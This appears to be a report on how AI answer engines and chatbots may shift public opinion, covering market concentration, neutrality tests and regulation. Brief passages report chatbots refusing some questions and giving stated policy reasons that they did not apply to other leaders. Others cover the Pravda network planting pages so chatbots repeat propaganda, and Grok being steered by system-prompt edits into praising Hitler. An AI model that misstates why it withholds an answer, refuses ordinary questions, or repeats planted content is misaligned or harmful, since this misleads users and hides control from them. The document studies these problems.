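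A person can worry about jobs and privacy and still believe what a chatbot tells her about fluoride. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults how chatbots affected their own lives, three in ten said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots made them less informed.

Averages also combine users with people who have never tried the tools. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people overall trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 44% of users and 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

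People choose to open a chatbot, but an AI Overview appears whether or not they trust it. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted information from AI. Hiding the summaries added 0.19 clicks per search among the less trusting and 0.27 among the more trusting, a difference that could be due to chance. So even people who said they didn't much trust AI opened fewer pages when a summary appeared. This doesn't prove that they believed the summary, since they may have doubted it but not thought the question worth another click.

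### What people say about checking

People report checking AI answers far more often than the logs record. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of respondents had seen an AI answer to a search in the previous week. Half of those who had seen one said they trusted such answers. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they were more careful about health and politics and checked those answers against traditional sources.

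A third of people say they regularly open sources, which is hard to reconcile with logs of clicks on sources in only 1% of visits. The surveys covered different countries, and someone who checks one answer in 20 might call that "regularly". But people also tend to overstate habits that sound responsible, so the logs are better evidence of how often people check answers. The logs are still incomplete, since a reader can also check an answer by opening an ordinary link or asking a doctor.

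In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, about 44% of people who used chatbots for news said they often clicked through to news sources. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so those who always or often clicked through from chatbots made up just 4% of everyone surveyed, compared with 19% for search engines. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to give verification as a reason for clicking, which suggests that some remain doubtful about what they read.

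### Political questions are mostly requests for help

Surveys show who uses chatbots for politics but not what they ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 study by Gary Ziwen Zu, examines 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Language models sorted the users' messages by subject and purpose. About 3.9% of the conversations contained anything political, defined broadly enough to include asking how a government benefit works.

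Zu sorted the political messages by what the user wanted:

- 64.7% asked for information or an explanation.
- 13.0% asked for help with writing.
- 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document.
- 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

In the largest collection, elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of political conversations, while government services accounted for almost 19%. A chatbot has little chance to change someone's politics while helping with a tax form. These figures suggest that voters don't often argue about politics with chatbots, which fits the British election survey, in which about 13% of voters had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

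Some of this practical use could still be harmful. The largest category, requests for information, includes the neutral questions where framing could matter most. A resident who asks what fluoride does, for example, has expressed no opinion and may be more open to influence than someone who came to argue.

The conversations are also not a representative sample. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations in the largest collection but 18.7% in a collection of chats that users had chosen to share publicly. In a sample, human coders disagreed with the software's label on about 23% of the messages it had classified as political. Use also changes with events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated and emotional, with no similar change elsewhere.

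### A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population

The laboratory and everyday results can be combined to estimate how far a slanted summary might move public opinion. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, a summary that stressed benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale. Suppose that 40% of people search for an issue before a vote, and that 42% of those people see a summary, always with the same slant. The average shift across the whole population is then

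$$0.40 \times 0.42 \times 0.38 \approx 0.064$$

About 17% of people move by 0.38 points and the rest don't move at all, so the average shift is about 0.06 points, or 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, before any fading. If opinion was evenly split and followed a bell curve, the favoured side would end up with about 51.7% support, which could decide a very close vote but few others.

Each number in the estimate is uncertain, and the table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

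| Assumption changed | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.064 |
| 10% of people search for the issue | 0.016 |
| 18% of searchers see a summary | 0.027 |
| 65% of searchers see a summary | 0.099 |
| 60% of those shown a summary read it | 0.038 |
| 70% of summaries lean one way and 30% the other | 0.026 |
| The slant has a third of the laboratory effect | 0.021 |
| 40% of the shift remains after a month | 0.026 |

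The share of people who search is made up. It might be much lower for a local vote on fluoride and higher for a disease in the news. The 42% comes from all the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, while Chapekis and colleagues found summaries on 18% of searches a year earlier. Xu and colleagues found them on about 65% of trending searches phrased as questions, but on only 7.5% of those about politics. Using the 7.5% figure would reduce the average shift to 0.011.

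The calculation also treats a share of searches as a share of people. If each search independently had a 42% chance of showing a summary, about 80% of people who searched three times would see at least one, and the average shift would be about 0.12 even if further summaries had no extra effect. Google tends to treat searches on the same subject similarly, so the true increase would be smaller.

Assuming a uniform, one-sided slant probably exaggerates the effect most. Judging by the experiment on historical accounts, a model's default slant has roughly a third of the effect. If summaries leaned equally in both directions, the average shift would be zero, although individual readers' beliefs would still change.

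The experiment is also a weak guide to how often people read summaries, because its participants had little else to do. The table's 60% is the share of American adults who say they read AI summaries, used in place of the share of summaries they read. But the effect could be larger outside the laboratory, where a summary keeps some people from opening pages that might have contradicted it. Participants in that experiment could not open any links.

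The table leaves out some influences. Readers may repeat what they learned to friends who never searched, and campaigns and news reports may contradict it. A change in someone's attitude also doesn't necessarily change their vote. The benefit summaries had almost no measurable effect on support for policies (0.06 points), which would make the average shift about 0.01 points. The harm summaries changed policy views by 0.34 points, for an average shift of 0.06.

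Several of the cautious assumptions could easily hold at once. If summaries appear on 18% of searches, people read 60% of them, their slant splits 70–30 and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average shift would be less than 0.003 points. The evidence on everyday use is therefore consistent with effects ranging from almost none to large enough to tip a close vote.

### How large a direct test would have to be

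No published study has tracked people's beliefs over months of ordinary exposure to AI answers. Agarwal and Sen's extension could make one possible. Before a scheduled vote, researchers could use it to hide AI Overviews from half of the volunteers, save the summaries shown to the others, and ask everyone about the issue on the ballot several times until well after polling day. They would also have to record chatbot use, since people without summaries could get a similar answer from ChatGPT.

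The main obstacle is that the expected effect is small. The average shift would be only 0.064 points, a *d* of about 0.04, because most people in the study would never see a relevant summary. Researchers would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they could recruit only people who were going to search for the issue, about 1,400 per group would be enough. Agarwal and Sen compared two groups of fewer than 400 people each, so they would probably have missed an effect of this size even if they had asked about beliefs.

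## Who controls the answers, and the dispute over concentration

The estimate of how far slanted summaries could shift a whole population's beliefs assumed that all their readers saw the same slant. That assumption is plausible only if most people rely on a few engines, or if many engines give nearly the same answer.

### How concentrated the market is

StatCounter, a web analytics company, put Google's share of searches worldwide at about 90% in 2025, a figure that has hardly changed since chatbots appeared. StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to other websites, so it misses searches that end without a click and may understate the share of an engine that answers on its own page. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts Google's share of American searches in 2020 at nearly 90% and that of Microsoft's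 Bing at 6%.

Chatbot shares have changed much faster. According to the analytics company Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to about 21%. These figures exclude phone apps. Both products have since reached a billion users. Google, which makes Gemini, leads in search and is ChatGPT's largest challenger in chatbots.

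Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Google has 90% of searches, which alone contributes 8,100. If ChatGPT handles one-fifth as many "search-like" queries as Google, as OpenAI says, then for every 90 Google searches there are 18 on ChatGPT and 10 on other search engines. In this wider market, Google has 76% and ChatGPT 15%, which gives an index of about 6,100.

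By this measure, chatbots have made the market less concentrated, but its concentration is still more than three times the threshold. The calculation depends on OpenAI's unexplained definition of a search-like query. It also counts everyone who types "facebook" into Google to reach Facebook, so ChatGPT's share of real questions may be well above 15%.

### Few providers and identical answers are different problems

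The number of providers determines how many companies could change what most people read, but not whether their answers agree. Five rival engines might all leave out the concentration at which fluoride is linked to lower IQ if they learned from similar text and retrieve the same health agency's page. A single engine can also vary, since Google's answers to the same trending search on different days cited few of the same pages.

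The fear that a company will deliberately tilt an election is a concern about concentration. The shared-error argument is instead that many people will receive the same mistakes, a problem that more competitors would reduce only if they made different ones. The number of brands can overstate how much variety there is, because some small search engines, including DuckDuckGo, get many of their results from Bing.

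### Companies that test their own neutrality

AI companies now publish rules on political questions and test their models against them. OpenAI's rules tell its models to take an objective point of view by default. In October 2025 it released results from about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political directions and in both calm and angry tones. Another model checked the replies for five faults:

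- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- amplifying the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- declining to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics. If political requests make up 3.9% of ChatGPT conversations, as they did in the public chat logs that Zu studied, the rate among political replies could be as high as 0.26%.

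Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay supporting each party's health policy, and scored whether the model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic scored two rival models above its own, which makes its results more believable. But its test used mirrored requests, which can't show which consideration a model puts first when a resident asks a neutral question about fluoride. OpenAI's test included neutral questions, but an OpenAI model scored the answers. Neither company measured what readers believed after reading the answers.

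### An owner who disliked an answer

The clearest case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low fertility rates as the biggest threat, a favourite concern of Musk's. The *New York Times* reported the episode that September. It also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

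Much of the change came from a few sentences in Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing these instructions takes minutes and needs no retraining, but the results can be hard to predict. Days before the fertility answer, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI deleted posts and apologised.

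Earlier that year, in February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed both incidents on employees acting without approval, and after the May incident it started publishing Grok's system prompts.

Outsiders noticed all this partly because Grok posts in public and its instructions were available to read. A subtler change to a private chatbot with secret instructions would be much harder to spot. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test four months after the Hitler posts, which also suggests that testing the underlying model can miss the effects of a product's instructions.

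### A government that buys the product

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order takes a side in a political dispute even though it requires neutrality, because its main example of a distorting ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

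The requirements are milder than the title implies. A company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to request documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks. The office also required a way for users to report biased output.

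The order doesn't cover the chatbots the public uses. It could still affect them, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government. No published study shows that this has happened. To show it, researchers would have to test the same questions before and after a change and find evidence of why the company made it. There was no such evidence of Google's reasons for the rise in its Covid answers after Trump took office.

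China's rules go much further, since they apply to public services and forbid whole categories of content.

### Outsiders who plant content

People outside the company can influence an answer by publishing pages for the engine to find. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that republishes propaganda in many languages and has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time.

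Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller problem in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the replies they collected repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly on questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard had built its questions around the network's own false claims, which probably explains much of the difference. Planted content seems to work mainly in data voids, where there is little reliable information, so it is a larger danger with an obscure rumour about a town's water than with a well-known national debate.

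### Editorial power without editorial duties

Critics say the large providers now do the work of editors without the same obligations. A newspaper has a named editor, prints corrections and can be sued for libel. It is less clear who is responsible for an AI Overview. American law shields websites from most liability for what other people write, but courts have not settled whether that protection covers text generated by a company's own model. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview's incorrect statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

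Libel law protects the reputations of people and companies. It would not help a reader who received an accurate but one-sided answer about fluoride, and newspapers have no legal duty to be balanced either. The comparison with editors is therefore a stronger argument for corrections and accountability for false statements than for a duty of neutrality.

Google counters that the market is more competitive than ever, DW reported when the European Commission opened its inquiry. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta partly agreed, calling generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. According to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*, technology policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali replied in a court brief that AI can't keep Google's search monopoly in check because the monopoly's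 profits paid for Google's AI. Those profits explain why Google is a strong competitor in AI, but it still has a large rival in ChatGPT, which has a billion users.

Defenders also argue that users can compare engines. Comparing works when the fault is visible. El Touny, for example, asked three other chatbots and found that Copilot's refusal was unusual. But someone who reads a smooth answer with a fact missing has no reason to ask a second engine. In the vehicle experiment, nobody who saw a wrong measurement asked about it again.

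Some of these defenders think government rules on neutrality are a greater danger than the companies, because a government can impose one idea of balance on every engine. The American order makes this fear more credible. The objection is strong against rules about what answers may contain, but much weaker against rules that make companies disclose their own policies, because the companies would still decide the content.

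### Publishers who lose their readers

Publishers make a different complaint, that answer engines take readers away from the sources the engines depend on. Tim Cowen, a lawyer who advises publishers' groups, said in a comment quoted by DW that "Google has broken the bargain that underpins the internet". Under that bargain, websites let Google copy their pages, and Google sent them readers in return.

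The strongest evidence is the 39.8% drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. Small sites may lose the most traffic. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht of 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their searching didn't change for about five months, then fell to 21.7% below its earlier level. Their visits to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to the millions of small sites that make up the bottom quarter of web traffic fell by 41.8%.

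These people chose to use chatbots early, so they may not be typical, and the chatbots of 2023 seldom linked to sources. Publishers' own figures are even harder to interpret. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, but AI Overviews didn't exist for the first two years of that period. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Google were "relatively stable". That could be true even if news sites lost many clicks, as long as other kinds of sites gained some.

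The effect on belief would be slow and indirect. If a local newspaper closes, the results of the city's water tests may go unreported, and every answer engine will then lack them. No company would have chosen this omission, and no audit of citations could detect it. Researchers have not yet measured whether the loss of sources has made answers worse.

### The American search case

The main proceedings are about competition, and none requires a company to frame an answer fairly. They could still change which companies write the answers and what those companies may use.

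In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying to be the exclusive default on browsers and phones. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, and about half of American searches went through the defaults they secured, according to the US Department of Justice. Many people don't know they can change the default.

Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. It bans exclusive deals and requires Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors. Google must also supply them with search results (*syndication*). The court rejected harsher measures, including the sale of the Chrome browser, mandatory choice screens and a complete ban on payments for default placement.

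The judgment also covers AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its search dominance to AI, and named OpenAI as a company that should easily requalify each year for the shared data.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants Google banned from paying for default placement, because Google can still outbid any rival for a non-exclusive default. Both asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they are disputing how to carry out the remedies, which last six years.

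### Britain's rules for publishers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in regulating AI answers themselves. It can impose rules on a company with entrenched market power without finding that the company broke the law. On 3 June 2026, its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers and AI training while remaining in ordinary search. Publishers can withdraw a single page or a whole section of a site, and Google must not lower their ranking in response. Google has up to nine months to comply, so the rules may not take full effect until March 2027.

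Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and tell publishers which visits came from AI features. Google had objected that an attribution duty might force it to list dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA dropped a draft reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, because no one, including Google, could easily identify those sources.

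Two other decisions matter more for readers. The CMA dropped a plan to make Google publish measures of how factual its AI answers are, partly because Google's rivals would not have to do the same. Google must still explain how it checks factuality. The CMA also refused to require a complaints procedure for misattributed content, because it thought this could be too onerous for an index of several billion websites. Publishers can instead withdraw the affected page, which removes their content but doesn't correct the answer for people who have already read it.

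The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) sets a second rule, which requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features. The rule covers how Google ranks sources, but not how its model words the answers it writes from them. The CMA has postponed a decision on fair payment for publishers. In September it proposed choice screens for phones and browsers, but it had not announced a final decision on them by early December.

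### The European inquiry

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content in a way that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). The Commission has not reached a finding.

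Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that in July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use an opt-out that Google had introduced worldwide the month before. Five French publishing organisations added a complaint on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews arrived in France. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence. The Commission could impose binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global revenue.

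Two other European cases are easy to confuse with this inquiry. In July 2026 the Commission found that Google favoured its own shopping, travel and similar services in search results, but that decision doesn't cover AI Overviews. The Commission has also ordered Google to share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026).

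Turkey acted faster. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an interim order of 8 October requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews while staying in search.

### Claim-level citations and marks for disputed points

Aral and colleagues want every substantial claim in an AI answer to link to the exact passage that supports it, which would make unsupported claims easier to find. In the largest audit, the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. Auditors and journalists would benefit most. But few readers open cited links, and links raise trust even when they are invalid, so adding more links could make a bad answer more persuasive.

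Better citations would also leave framing and omission untouched, as in the answer about nicotine.

Answer engines can mark disputed points so that a single answer doesn't hide disagreement. The best evidence for doing this is indirect. In the vehicle experiment, highlighting doubtful measurements in red roughly doubled accuracy on the difficult question. A mark on a political claim would have to be equally specific, since a general notice that AI may be biased had no detectable effect on persuasion. For example, the note "Researchers disagree about effects below 1.5 milligrams per litre" could appear beside the claim about those effects.

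Somebody has to decide which claims an answer engine marks as disputed. A company could mark settled science as contested to please a government, or leave a real dispute unmarked to avoid trouble. Companies also have a commercial reason not to mark disputes, because signs of doubt reduce trust in their product.

Aral and colleagues also propose diversity targets for reliable sources, so that engines draw on a wider range of sites. These targets could bring in smaller publishers, but an engine can still write a one-sided answer from balanced pages, as one did about zoos.

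### Notice when an answer is withheld

With a notice, readers would at least know that a company had chosen to withhold an answer. Adding one should be easy, since Xu and colleagues found a hidden notice already in the code of some results pages.

A notice that an AI answer is missing would be useful only where a policy on sensitive topics blocked the answer, because most searches without an AI answer are for things like shops and login pages. The notice should state the policy, since some readers would otherwise take the silence as evidence of a cover-up. The stated policy would also have to be the real reason, and in the Oversight Board's tests models sometimes cited policies that they didn't apply to other leaders. Suzor, a member of the Board, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that companies should disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced a reply.

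The American, British and European proceedings don't require such a notice, although it would address the least visible form of control. Publishing the list of restricted topics would partly achieve the same aim and let researchers check whether the company follows its own rules.

### Publisher opt-outs

Opt-outs give publishers control over their work, but they probably won't bring readers back. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that people click much less when a summary appears. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the summary from other publishers' pages. Clicks stay low, and the newspaper loses any visits it got from links inside the summary. Clicks recover only if so many publishers withdraw that no summary appears. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would be better off leaving together.

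Opt-outs could also make answers worse. A newspaper that depends on advertising has a reason to withdraw, while a campaign group that wants its message repeated has none. If careful publishers leave and campaigners stay, an answer about fluoride, for example, will draw on a more partisan set of pages. Agarwal and Sen warn that answers may deteriorate if high-quality publishers withdraw on a large scale, though nobody has measured this.

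Payment would give publishers a reason to stay. In August, a French press association asked the country's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Agarwal and Sen point out that licence fees don't replace subscriptions and direct contact with readers, could leave publishers dependent on Google, and may go mostly to large companies with bargaining power. More prominent links would address publishers' lost visits more directly.

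### Access for outside researchers

Outside auditors can't see the thresholds Google uses, how many people saw a given answer or why a topic went unanswered. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, said in a press release that it had used new European rules to request internal data from Google on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. Researchers could use the same kind of access to study withheld answers.

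The CMA's decision on factuality shows why access matters. It dropped the measures partly because it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services. Such evidence is hard to produce while none of the companies publishes comparable figures. Having an outside body run the same test on all the large engines would avoid putting Google alone at a disadvantage.

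Better data on answers still wouldn't show what people believe. To learn that, researchers would need a company's help to run an experiment, because the effect is so small that a university would struggle to recruit enough people to detect it. A company could easily hide summaries from millions of users. It would also have to agree in advance to publish the result, because it could otherwise withhold an awkward finding.

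### A choice of engines

Under the CMA's plan, Android phones and the Chrome browser would prompt users to choose a search service on first use and every year afterwards. The CMA (2026) now wants the options to include AI assistants that meet certain criteria. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google opposes this, OpenAI supports wider eligibility, and DuckDuckGo fears that the method for allocating places would favour large AI apps.

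Choice screens address the power of defaults, and a company that can lose users has more reason to avoid a scandal over slanted answers. But they don't help people notice a slant in the engine they picked. People might also pick an engine because it shares their politics, which would protect the country from one company's bias but leave each group with answers that suit it.

Under the American remedies, syndication lets a new competitor offer good results without indexing the whole web, but those results come from Google. If several new engines base their answers on the same results, the answers will grow more alike even though the market has more providers. Sharing data would carry less of this risk, because each company could use the data to build its own ranking.
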